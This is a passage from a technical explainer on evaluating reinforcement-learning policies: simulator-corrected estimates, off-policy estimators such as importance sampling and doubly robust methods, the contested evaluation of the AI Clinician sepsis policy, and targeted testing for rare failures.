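The tester first draws a large number of situations at random from those the robot will face, and simulates all of them. Next, the tester picks n of these situations at random and runs the real robot in them. Write Yᵢ for the real score in situation i and fᵢ for the simulated one. With N further situations that are only simulated, the estimate is

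μ̂ = (1/(n + N)) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ).

The first sum covers all n + N situations, and the second covers only the n that have a real result. Suppose the simulated success rate is 50% over 1,000 situations. In the 60 situations with real trials, the robot succeeds 64% of the time in reality and 52% in simulation. The simulator underestimates the success rate by 12 points on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 62%. Because the tester chose the 60 situations at random, the correction is right on average even if the simulator is very inaccurate.

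A poor simulator doesn't make the interval invalid, but it does make it wide. With a very large number of simulated runs, nearly all the remaining error comes from the correction, whose variance is that of Y − f divided by n. Real trials alone would give the variance of Y divided by n. If real and simulated scores vary equally and have correlation ρ, the ratio of the two variances is

2(1 − ρ).

A correlation of 0.8 would save 60% of the real trials, and a correlation of 0.5 would save none. With any lower correlation, using the simulator would make this estimate less precise.

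In practice, adding simulations modestly reduced the number of real trials needed. Badithela and colleagues took a policy that had learned to pick up a tomato and tested it on about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 of these objects in the real sample and a correlation of 0.72 between real and simulated scores, up to 700 additional simulations narrowed the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Reaching that width took over 25% fewer real trials than it would have without a simulator. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was over 20%.

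In a third experiment the correlation was about −0.05, and simulation gave no benefit. Badithela and colleagues used the same robot and object positions as in the second experiment, except that they removed the most difficult position. Without it, simulation no longer predicted which trials would go well. A tester therefore can't assume that a simulator that helped with one set of situations will help with another.

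The guarantee also requires the simulated situations to come from the same population as the real ones. This condition held only approximately in these experiments, because the researchers took the additional simulated objects from online libraries and filtered them to resemble the real objects.

The method has a more basic limit when failures are rare. Suppose the simulator and the real robot agree in all 300 paired trials, and neither ever fails. By the rule of three, the simulator could still be missing a real failure in up to 1% of situations. A million more simulated runs without a failure wouldn't lower that bound, which is the same one the 300 real trials give alone. To demonstrate a lower failure rate, the tester needs more real trials, a justified assumption about the simulator's errors, or a way to focus the trials on situations where failures are likely.

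## Estimating a policy's value from data another policy collected

Running the target policy is slow and may harm someone, but many organisations already have records from running a different policy. Off-policy evaluation uses those records to estimate the target policy's value. Some methods give more weight to the recorded runs that the target policy would likely produce. Others fit a model to the records and use it to calculate the value, and several combine the two approaches.

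All of them need coverage, and they assume the log includes whatever influenced the behaviour policy's choices. The coverage requirement is weaker than for finding the best policy. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the log has to cover only the situations and actions that the target policy would lead to.

### Importance sampling

Suppose the delivery robot makes a single trip, again with a penalty of 20 for getting stuck. A long trip earns 1. A short trip earns 2 nine times in ten and −18 otherwise, which averages 0. The behaviour policy takes the short route 20% of the time, and the target policy would take it 80% of the time. The target policy's true value is therefore 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, but the owner doesn't know this and has only a log of trips.

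Importance sampling multiplies each recorded return by its importance weight. Write b for the behaviour policy and π for the target policy. A run with actions a₀, a₁, … in states s₀, s₁, … gets the weight

w = [π(a₀|s₀) / b(a₀|s₀)] × [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × …

and the estimate from n runs is

Ĵ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ.

The run's probabilities under π and b include the same factors for how the environment responds. These factors cancel when we divide the probability under π by the probability under b, so we don't need a model of the environment to compute the weight. The estimate is unbiased because multiplying a run's probability under b by its weight gives its probability under π.

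For the robot, a short trip has weight 0.8/0.2 = 4 and a long trip has weight 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Suppose the log contains eight long trips and two short ones. If neither short trip got stuck, the estimate is

(8 × 0.25 × 1 + 2 × 4 × 2) / 10 = 1.8.

If one of them did, its return of −18 is also multiplied by 4, and the estimate falls to −6.2.

| Short trips that got stuck | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
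| None | 81% | 1.8 |
| One | 18% | −6.2 |
| Both | 1% | −14.2 |

The average of these estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 0.2. But no log of this kind gives an estimate close to 0.2, and most give one that is too high. The weighted return of one logged trip has a standard deviation of 10.7, compared with 5.4 for the return of a trip by the target policy itself. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 11,500 logged trips, compared with about 2,900 trips by the target policy.

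### Why long runs are so much harder

The robot's weights average 1, but their mean square is

0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 4² = 3.25.

If a run consists of ten such trips, its weight is the product of ten of these factors, and the mean square of the weight is 3.25¹⁰, or about 131,000. A typical logged run has two short trips and a weight of about 0.0002. A run with eight short trips, which is typical of the target policy, has a weight of 4,096, but the behaviour policy produces such a run only about once in 13,600 runs. The estimate is therefore usually based on runs with very small weights, and occasionally a single run with a large weight dominates it.

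The effective sample size measures this loss. It is

ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²,

which equals n if all the weights are the same and approaches 1 if one run has nearly all the weight. For the ten single trips it is 100/32.5, or about 3.1. With many runs, it is roughly n divided by the mean squared weight, so a million logged runs of ten trips each are worth about 7.6 runs by the target policy. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) compares estimators on simulated robot tasks with 768 steps. At 3.25 per decision, the mean squared weight over a run that long would be about 10³⁹³.

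The effective sample size is only a rough guide, because it ignores the returns. In the single-trip example, the returns vary most on the short trips, which also have the largest weights, so the true loss is a factor of 4.0 instead of 3.25. The effective sample size can also be far too high. If all ten logged trips are long, every weight is 0.25 and the effective sample size is 10, the highest possible value, even though the log contains no information about the short route.

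Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applied these weights in a small grid world, where runs last up to 100 steps and returns are scaled between 0 and 1. He used 500,000 runs of a random policy to evaluate a better one, whose true value was 0.900. About 70% of the weighted returns were close to 0, and the largest was 68.261. The average over all the runs was correct to three decimal places, but an average over only a few would usually have been much too low.

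Half a million runs were enough there, but they would not have been enough for another pair of policies Thomas tested. One sequence of moves occurs about half the time under the target policy but has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷ under the behaviour policy. That sequence accounts for about half of the target policy's value, and it never appeared in the data. The estimator is still unbiased, but only because its expected value includes runs that are too unlikely ever to be recorded.

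### Per-decision and weighted forms

A reward can't depend on decisions that the agent hasn't made yet. Per-decision importance sampling therefore weights each reward using only the decisions that came before it. Write ρₜ for the product of the first t ratios and Rₜ for the reward after the t-th decision. The estimate is the average over runs of

Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ ρₜRₜ.

The per-decision estimate is still unbiased. In a run of ten trips, the weight on the first reward has a mean square of 3.25, and only the weight on the last reward has the full mean square of 131,000. On the 500,000 runs from the random policy, Thomas found that the per-decision estimates from single runs lay between about 0.80 and 1.60, and their average was again 0.900. However, if the only reward comes at the end of the run, the per-decision estimate is identical to the ordinary one.

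Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs:

Ĵ = Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

Suppose the robot's log contains seven long trips and three short ones, all without mishap. Ordinary importance sampling divides the weighted sum of returns, 25.75, by the number of trips, 10. The result is 2.575, although no trip can earn more than 2. Weighted importance sampling divides the same sum by the total of the weights, 13.75, which gives 1.87. A weighted estimate always lies between the lowest and highest recorded returns.

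The weighted form is biased. With one logged trip, the weight cancels and the estimate is that trip's return, which averages 0.8, the value of the behaviour policy. The bias disappears as the log grows, and the variance is usually so much lower that the weighted form is more accurate overall. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) pick a promising policy with the weighted form, then test its safety with the ordinary form, because their guarantee relies on an unbiased estimate.

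Thomas showed that an earlier weighted per-decision estimator does not converge to the true value, although researchers had believed it did. In undiscounted runs of ten steps, it converges to a tenth of the true value even when the target and behaviour policies are the same. His corrected version divides by a separate sum of weights at each time step.

All these forms need the behaviour policy's action probabilities. A computer system can record them as it acts, but if people made the decisions, the evaluator has to estimate the probabilities from the log. The importance-sampling baseline in *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2021) uses probabilities estimated this way. Estimating them can introduce further bias.

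### The direct method

The direct method learns how the environment behaves or what actions are worth, instead of reweighting runs. For the robot, we can average the returns on each route and weight the averages by the target policy's probability of choosing each route. In the log with seven long trips and three safe short ones, the averages are 1 and 2, so the estimate is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8. It would still be 1.8 with two or four safe short trips, so chance variation in how often the behaviour policy chose each route no longer affects the estimate. But the true value is 0.2, and we can't tell how often the robot gets stuck from a few safe trips, whichever estimator we use.

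For longer runs, there are two main versions. One estimates r and P from the log and runs the target policy inside the resulting model, much like testing a robot in a world model. The other, fitted Q evaluation, learns the target policy's action values without predicting what the next state will be. It starts with Q̂₀ = 0, and in round k it calculates a target for each recorded step from s to s′ with reward R:

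y = R + γ Σₐ′ π(a′|s′) Q̂ₖ₋₁(s′, a′).

It then fits Q̂ₖ to these targets by regression and repeats. The final estimate is the average of Σₐ π(a|s₀) Q̂(s₀, a) over the starting states. Unlike Q-learning, the method doesn't use the highest action value in the next state, so it avoids that source of overestimation.

The direct method doesn't multiply ratios over a run, so its variance is usually much lower than that of importance sampling. But if the chosen type of model can't represent the true values, the estimate is biased, and more data won't remove the bias. Fitted Q evaluation also combines all three elements of the deadly triad, so it may not converge.

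### Doubly robust estimation

We can use the log to correct the direct method's errors, much as a few real trials can correct a simulator. With V̂(s) for the average of Q̂(s, a) over the target policy's actions, the doubly robust estimate is the average over runs of

V̂(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ ρₜ [ Rₜ + γV̂(sₜ) − Q̂(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) ].

The bracketed term is the error in the model's prediction for one recorded step, and the importance weight adjusts for how often the target policy would take that step. The estimator is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the weights or the action values are correct. This property is exact when Q̂ is estimated from separate data.

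Suppose the robot's model ignores the risk of getting stuck and values a short trip at 2. The direct estimate is 1.8. One logged trip in 50 is a short trip that gets stuck, and each of these contributes a correction of 4 × (−20) = −80. On average, the corrections lower the estimate by 1.6, to the true value of 0.2. *High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation without Sample Splitting using an Onsager Correction* (2026) similarly distinguishes, for one-step problems, between its direct estimator, which targets the fitted model's value, and its doubly robust estimator, which targets the policy's true value.

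A good model can also reduce the variance, but not always by much. If short trips were perfectly safe, ordinary importance sampling would have a standard deviation of 3.1 per trip, and a correct model would reduce it to zero. With the real risk of getting stuck, even a correct model leaves the standard deviation at 10.7, because nearly all the noise comes from an event the model can't predict, multiplied by a weight of 4. The model that ignores the risk raises it slightly, to 11.2. Over long runs, the weights ρₜ grow as they do in importance sampling.

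### Weighting by state visits

In the run of ten trips, the robot starts every trip from the depot, so its earlier decisions don't affect the current trip, and multiplying by their ratios only adds noise. We could instead weight each trip by its own ratio, 4 or 0.25, which would keep the mean square of the weights at 3.25 however many trips there are.

This is a special case of weighting by state visits. Let d(s, a) be the share of the target policy's steps, discounted by γ, that it spends in state s taking action a, and let ν(s, a) be the share of logged steps with that state and action. The weight on a logged step is

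w(s, a) = d(s, a) / ν(s, a),

and the estimated value is 1/(1 − γ) times the average of w(s, a) × R over all logged steps.

The endless version of the robot problem, with γ = 0.9 and no penalty for getting stuck, is an example. If the robot chooses its route by tossing a coin, it is at the depot on 91% of the steps in a long log and stuck on the other 9%. Under "always short", the discounted shares are 86% and 14%. Each logged short trip therefore gets a weight of 1.89, each stuck step gets 1.55, and each long trip gets 0. These weights give an estimate of 17.19, which is the correct value. With whole-run weights, only about one logged run in a million would still have a nonzero weight after 20 visits to the depot, because a single long trip reduces a run's weight to zero.

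d is unknown because nobody has run the target policy. But it must satisfy a balance equation similar to Bellman's, in which visits to a state come either from runs that start there or from other states that lead to it. An algorithm can estimate the ratio w by looking for weights that make the logged transitions satisfy this equation. This avoids the exponential growth in variance, but errors in the estimated ratio cause bias. The method also needs the recorded state to be Markov, because otherwise the balance equation doesn't describe the process correctly. Importance sampling over whole runs doesn't need this assumption, as long as both policies choose their actions from what the log records.

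### What benchmark studies found

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments. They obtained each target policy's true value from 10,000 runs and counted how often each estimator came within 10% of the best one. No estimator was consistently the best, but they could say where some of them tended to do well:

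| Estimator | Recommended conditions | Near the best |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted per-decision importance sampling | Short runs, similar policies | 4.7% |
| State-visit weighting | Long runs, similar policies | 19.0% |
| Fitted Q evaluation | Random environments, very different policies | 23.7% |
| MAGIC with fitted Q evaluation | Model a poor match for the environment | 30.0% |

MAGIC is a hybrid that can use doubly robust estimation for the early part of a run and the direct method for the rest.

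Several of their results contradicted common beliefs. Doubly robust methods were often less accurate than the direct method, for example when the environment was random and data were scarce, or when the behaviour policy's probabilities had to be estimated. Run length wasn't always the main source of error. In one comparison, longer runs made the error ten times larger, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies made it 100 times larger. In the Atari racing game Enduro, with runs of 1,000 steps, no direct method was clearly more accurate than the average return in the log, which ignores the target policy.

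*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) introduced DOPE, a shared set of logs and target policies. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), some of the logs mix random exploration with human demonstrations and other sources to resemble practical data. DOPE measures the error in the estimated values, how well the estimates rank the policies, and the regret, which is the gap in true value between the best available policy and the one with the highest estimate.

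Ranking policies is easier than forecasting their values, but it is also unreliable. *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021) tested its own method against several standard estimators on 12 tasks. Each standard estimator had a negative rank correlation on at least one task, so it tended to rank worse policies above better ones there. Ranking accuracy depends heavily on how far the target policies depart from the data. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), fitted value estimates had rank correlations above 0.9 on most tasks for policies trained to stay close to the behaviour policy. For an algorithm without that restriction, the correlation was quite low on the hardest tasks.

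The best method has also changed. Voloshin and colleagues found that fitted models of the environment were among the worst direct methods on complex tasks, but *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) described a method based on a learned model of the environment as the state of the art on DOPE.

Two reasonable measures of success can favour different estimators. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) studied one-step decisions about who should receive a limited resource. The direct method identified the best policy more often than importance sampling did, but with up to seven candidate policies, importance sampling had slightly lower regret. When importance sampling chose the wrong policy, that policy must have been closer in value to the best one, on average.

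### Choosing an estimator without the true value

Researchers could tell which estimator was most accurate in the benchmarks because they ran the target policies to find their true values. An evaluator who has only a log can't do this. Voloshin and colleagues' recommendations help, but they depend on facts that may also be unknown, such as how well a model matches the environment. The evaluator can find the behaviour policy's value from the log and check an estimator against it, but this is a weak test. When the target and behaviour policies are the same, every importance weight is 1, so the estimator has no difference between the policies to correct for.

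In most of machine learning, developers choose between models by comparing their predictions with held-back data. Estimated action values are harder to check because the log doesn't contain the true ones. The squared temporal-difference error on held-back steps is an unreliable substitute because it can favour the wrong model.

Suppose an agent starts in a state with no reward and moves with equal probability to a good state, which gives a reward of 10, or a bad one, which gives −10. The run then ends, and there is no discounting. The true values of the three states are 0, 10 and −10. With these values, the error on the first step is always 10 or −10, because the next state is random. The second step has no error, so the squared errors add up to 100 per run. A model that wrongly estimates the values as 0, 5 and −5 has an error of 5 or −5 on each step, so its squared errors add up to only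 50, and it scores better than the true values.

van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, explain that the squared error includes the randomness of the next state as well as the model's mistake, and that the amount of randomness it includes differs from model to model. Removing it directly would generally take two independent outcomes of the same action in the same state, and a log usually contains only one.

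Their solution compares the candidate models in pairs. To test model i against model j, it multiplies i's temporal-difference error on each held-back step by the difference between the two models' values, then averages the products. Random errors cancel in the average because they can be positive or negative. If j is correct, the difference between the models is exactly i's mistake, so the average will tend to reveal it. The method then subtracts a penalty that limits the influence of poor comparison models and chooses the candidate whose worst score is lowest. In the example, the true values would score 0 and the halved values would score above 0, so the method would choose the true values.

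On 60 test cases with the simulated Hopper robot, this method chose models with an average error of 1.78 in the estimated return, compared with 6.75 for models chosen by squared temporal-difference error. The two versions of the tournament from *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) had errors of 2.46 and 3.09.

The results were much worse on 220 harder cases based on DOPE policies. For each case, van der Laan and colleagues fitted 60 models by fitted Q evaluation, varying the network, the learning rate and the length of training. They measured errors as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies' true values in each environment. The pairwise methods all averaged an error of about 0.6, and using the squared temporal-difference error gave 0.73. Someone who knew the best and worst values could guess their midpoint every time and never be off by more than 0.5.

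## How estimates from logged data go wrong, with sepsis treatment as the case

A hospital that wants to evaluate a new treatment policy from its records has to rely on four assumptions:

- The log covers every action the target policy would take, in the situations where it would take it.
- The log includes everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome.
- The evaluator knows how likely the behaviour policy was to choose each action.
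- The environment still works as it did during logging.

### What the data can reveal

Coverage is the easiest of these to check. If few logged runs resemble those the target policy would produce, the effective sample size is usually tiny and a handful of runs have nearly all the weight. The evaluator can also count how often the behaviour policy took each action the target policy recommends. This catches cases that the effective sample size misses, such as the robot's log of ten long trips.

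The direct method has no weights to inspect, so poor coverage is easier to overlook. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reports that policies learned from intensive-care records tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors usually treat these patients aggressively, and many die anyway. The records therefore link treatment with high mortality and contain almost no cases of such patients going untreated, so the algorithm selected the rarely tried option.

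When doctors made the decisions, the evaluator has to estimate the behaviour policy's probabilities, and *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) warns that the result depends critically on how accurate those estimates are. Small errors multiply over a run. If every estimated probability is 10% too low, the weight on a run of 13 decisions is about four times too high. Weighted importance sampling cancels an error that is the same for every run, but not one that is larger for sicker patients. The evaluator can test the probabilities on held-back records, for example by checking that doctors gave a drug in about 30% of the cases where the model predicted 30%.

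If the environment changes after logging ends, the log contains no sign of it. Suppose the delivery robot's risk of getting stuck on the short route has since risen from 10% to 30%. With the penalty of 20, a policy that takes the short route on 80% of trips is now worth −3 instead of 0.2. The weights and diagnostics all stay the same, so detecting the change requires new data.

### Causes that nobody recorded

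Suppose half of a hospital's patients are mildly ill and half are severely ill. A drug lowers mortality from 10% to 5% in mild cases and from 50% to 40% in severe ones. Doctors give it to 20% of the mild patients and 80% of the severe ones, but the log doesn't include severity. Mortality is 33% among treated patients and 18% among untreated ones, because most treated patients are severely ill.

| Policy | True mortality | Estimate from the log |
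|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 22.5% | 33% |
| Treat no one | 30% | 18% |

The drug saves lives, but the estimates make it appear to increase deaths. The usual diagnostics would not reveal the error, because doctors treat half of all patients, so every treated patient gets a weight of only 2 and the effective sample size is half the log. More records would make the estimates more precise without correcting them. If the log included severity, treated patients would get a weight of 5 in mild cases and 1.25 in severe ones, and the estimate for treating everyone would be correct.

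Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can show that a log includes every such cause. Researchers have to ask doctors what they took into account, then make sure the model's states preserve that information.

An evaluator can also calculate how much a hidden cause might affect the estimate. Using simulated sepsis patients, *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) lets the true transition probabilities differ from the logged ones by up to a chosen factor and estimates the policy's value in the worst case. One of its estimators gave a median value of 0.53 with no difference allowed, 0.52 with a factor of 2, and 0.34 with a factor of 4. The evaluator needs medical knowledge to choose a realistic factor.

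### Why a simple model may not help

The direct method seems to get around missing data, because a fitted model can generalise to states that the log doesn't contain. In ordinary regression, if the quantity we want is a weighted sum of d features and the data vary enough in all of them, we can predict it accurately even in unfamiliar cases.

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved that the same reasoning fails for long runs. They assumed that every policy's action values are exactly a weighted sum of d known features, and that the log covers those features as evenly as possible. Even so, estimating a policy's value can take on the order of

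(d/2)ᴴ

samples, where H is the number of steps in a run.

Their proof uses a problem in which errors grow at every step. With d = 8, each step has four ordinary states and one special state, and only the ordinary states appear in the log. The features make the special state worth twice as much as taking a certain action in an ordinary state. That action leads to the next step's special state, so values double with each step back from the end of the run. Over ten steps, an average final reward of 0.001 in the ordinary states corresponds to a value of about 1 at the start. But each final reward is either 1 or −1, so distinguishing an average of 0.001 from 0 takes about a million samples. Over 20 steps, the corresponding average is about a millionth, and distinguishing it from 0 takes about a trillion samples.

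This log lacks the special states, but better coverage wouldn't always solve the problem. Foster and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the standard form of state and action coverage isn't enough for efficient learning from fixed data, even if the model can represent the true values. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a later paper with the same main title, proved an exponential lower bound for evaluation when all the data come from one behaviour policy.

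These are worst-case results, so they don't mean that every long problem is this hard. Wang and colleagues describe two conditions that avoid the difficulty. One is that the target policy stays close to the data. The other, called completeness, is that if the features can represent a guess, they can also represent the result of putting that guess into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation.

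### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which an infection causes organs to fail. Patients often need intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, but the best doses are uncertain. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to look for a better policy.

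They took the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and divided each into four-hour steps. A clustering algorithm grouped the patients' measurements into 750 states. The 25 actions were combinations of five fluid doses and five vasopressor doses. Each admission earned a reward of 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with γ = 0.99. Policy iteration then found the best policy in this model, which left out treatments doctors had rarely given.

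They evaluated the policy with weighted importance sampling. They repeated the whole procedure 500 times with different clusterings, kept the policy with the highest 95% confidence lower bound, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. The median estimate was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doctors had given roughly the doses the AI policy recommended.

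Without discounting, a value of 84.5 would mean that about 8% of patients die. But the average run in the Boston data lasted about 14 steps, and over that time discounting reduces a survivor's 100 to about 87. If runs in the other hospitals were as long, 84.5 would mean that fewer than 2% die. The doctors' 56.9 would correspond to about 17%, close to the 16.4% who actually died in hospital. Komorowski and colleagues noted that all attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to develop treatments that reduce sepsis mortality had failed, so an improvement this large should have raised doubts about the estimate.

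In the university's announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Wighton wrote that the system had learned from the records of about 100,000 patients. In fact, it had learned from 13,666 admissions, and the rest were used for testing.

### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

Gottesman and colleagues described the weaknesses of this kind of evaluation months before the AI Clinician paper appeared, and three of them also co-wrote that paper. They learned their own policy from the same Boston database, again with 750 states, and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of these patients had received the recommended treatment at every step, so the other 3,830 had no weight in the estimate. Those 25 also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched the full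 treatment of only 167 patients.

Their policy was deterministic, while Komorowski and colleagues softened theirs for the evaluation so that it took the recommended action 99% of the time and one of the other 24 actions the remaining 1%. This gives every patient some weight, but if the 1% is shared equally, a single step where the clinician departed from the recommendation still lowers the weight by a factor of about 2,400, other things being equal. Patients received roughly the recommended amount of fluid only about 36% of the time. If agreement at each step were independent, about one 14-step run in 1.6 million would match the recommended fluid at every step.

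Gottesman and colleagues also found that their conclusions depended on the estimator. Unweighted importance sampling gave values far outside the possible range of −100 to 100. The direct method gave about 70, which was too high, because with their discount factor a policy under which nobody died would have a value of 50. A weighted doubly robust estimator gave the learned policy a higher value than the doctors' policy, but it relied on the same model, which overestimated values. With weighted per-decision importance sampling, which uses no model, that advantage disappeared and the best policy appeared to be never treating anyone. It appeared best because only patients who had received neither fluids nor vasopressors counted towards its estimate, and they were less ill to begin with.

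The link between mortality and following the recommended dose is also weak evidence. Gottesman and colleagues found the same link for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never gave treatment. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often. Most recommended doses were close to zero compared with the highest ones, so the gap between the actual and recommended dose mainly reflected how sick the patient was.

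### The dispute over the estimate

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues pointed out a similar warning sign in the AI Clinician paper itself, where giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment in most of the 500 models. They argued that the method compares the policies unfairly. If a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death lowers the doctors' score. But if the AI policy would have chosen a different dose, that patient's run gets almost no weight in the policy's estimate, so the death hardly affects its score.

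They also trained their own policy on 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. Its estimated value was about 40, compared with 15 to 20 for the doctors. Yet it recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure was dangerously low for hours.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied that this was a different model trained on different patients, so it was not evidence about theirs. They agreed that the score for giving no drugs was misleading because it came only from the healthiest patients. But they denied that the same bias explained the AI policy's score, since the AI policy gave more vasopressors than the doctors did. They added that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time.

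They were right about the retrained model, but their defence of the estimate is weaker. A policy can benefit from this bias without withholding treatment, as long as it agrees with doctors on easy cases and disagrees on hard ones. An action that doctors choose 5% of the time may be common enough to study on its own, but 14 such choices in a row would have a probability below 10⁻¹⁸ if they were independent.

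Komorowski and colleagues also reported that when they simulated the doctors' policy in their model, 22.47% of patients died, compared with 22.5% in reality. This close match supports the model's predictions for treatment doctors gave, but not for sequences of treatment they almost never gave. The test on data from other hospitals reduced the bias from choosing the best of 500 policies, but it used the same estimator, and doctors there may have relied on the same unrecorded information.

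The two sides disagreed less about what to do next. Komorowski and colleagues called the system "nowhere near ready" to direct treatment and said it needed prospective testing, which means trying it on new patients.

### Later policies and bedside tests

Researchers have continued to evaluate sepsis policies from records. *Machine learning-guided early treatment of sepsis* (Brant, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021) trained a policy on data from 14 hospitals and used weighted importance sampling to compare it with doctors. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) plotted mortality against the dose gap, although Gottesman and colleagues had shown four years earlier that useless policies produce the same pattern. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) studied how doctors respond to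 AI advice, but also estimated the value of the recommended treatments from held-out records.

Others have been more sceptical. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) proposed a sepsis policy but did not estimate its value, because a policy that never treated critical patients could get a misleadingly high score. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) said the field still faced "a severe evaluation challenge" and proposed another off-policy method.

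Researchers have begun testing the AI Clinician with doctors and in hospitals. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* studied what doctors prescribed in 24 patient scenarios when given the system's suggested doses. A first hospital study showed the system's advice to off-duty doctors, so the advice couldn't affect anyone's care. Find Trial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists 15 planned participants for that study. A second study, XP2, runs the system in real time at the bedside in four British intensive care units, according to the trial description on Syfrah. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* lists 64 participants, both doctors and patients, and no comparison group. These studies can show whether the system works with live data and whether doctors find its advice sensible, but not whether it saves lives.

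As of October 2026, no published trial appears to have compared survival with and without the AI Clinician, so the 2018 estimate is neither confirmed nor refuted. If the policy cut mortality from 16% to 2%, a randomised trial with about 75 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A fall from 16% to 14% would still save many lives, but detecting it would take about 5,000 patients in each group.

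## Estimating the probability of rare failures

A policy that fails once in 100,000 runs has a 99% chance of completing a 1,000-run test without a failure. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below ε takes about 3/ε runs without a failure, and even 63% confidence takes about 1/ε. Estimating the rate itself takes more runs. If the true rate is p, the standard error after n runs is about 1/√(np) as a fraction of p. Reducing this error to 10% takes about 100/p runs, or 10 million for the policy above.

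Uesato and colleagues faced this problem with a simulated humanoid whose only task was to stand without falling. After nearly 300,000 episodes of training, a typical controller fell once in 110,000 episodes. They would have needed about 330,000 test episodes, more than they had used for training, to have a 95% chance of seeing one fall. They instead concentrated the tests on situations where a fall was likely, then corrected the result for oversampling those situations.

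### Learning where an agent fails

The method needs a predictor f(x), which estimates the probability that the agent will fail if it starts in situation x. For the humanoid, x is a starting pose. For the other agent, which drives a simulated racing car, x is the shape of the track, and a failure is any collision with a wall. The predictor is a state value function with a reward of 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

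The final controller falls too rarely to provide enough examples to learn from. But earlier versions and versions with random exploration switched on fell more often, and the training records already contained those falls. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on these records to predict whether an episode would end in failure, given the starting situation, how far training had progressed and how much random exploration the controller was using. They left out records from the beginning of training, when the controller failed very often.

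The predictor can be useful even if it is wrong about how often the final controller fails. If every prediction is 100 times too high, the riskiest poses still rank highest, so the tests still concentrate on them.

### Finding a failure

To search for a fall, the method draws 10,000 random poses, picks the one with the highest predicted risk and runs the controller from there. It repeats this with new poses until the controller falls. Choosing the pose makes each round slower, at about 11 seconds compared with 2.5 for a random episode, but the search needs far fewer rounds. The table shows the expected number of episodes needed to find a failure, for the median of five agents in each task:

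| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting situations | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Replaying failures from training | None found | 10,000 |
| Failure predictor | 5 | 33 |

In the median case, the predictor reduced the number of episodes needed to find a failure by a factor of 198 in driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. The expected time to find a fall dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

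All this assumes that old and new versions of an agent fail in related ways. Replaying old failures tests a strict form of that assumption, that the final agent fails from the same starting situations as its predecessors. For the humanoid, replay was usually about 11 times faster than random testing, so the old failures carried some information. But one of the five controllers no longer fell from any of the recorded poses, although it still fell from others. In driving, the agents had trained on harder tracks than the test used. Fewer than 20 recorded failures were on tracks that the test could include, and none of these caused another crash.

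The predictor did much better because it could generalise from old failures to similar situations. This result supports the looser form of the assumption in these two tasks but can't establish it for others. Suppose a walking robot learns a faster gait late in training and starts tripping on loose gravel, where its earlier versions never tripped. The predictor would have no examples of this failure. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

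### Measuring the failure rate

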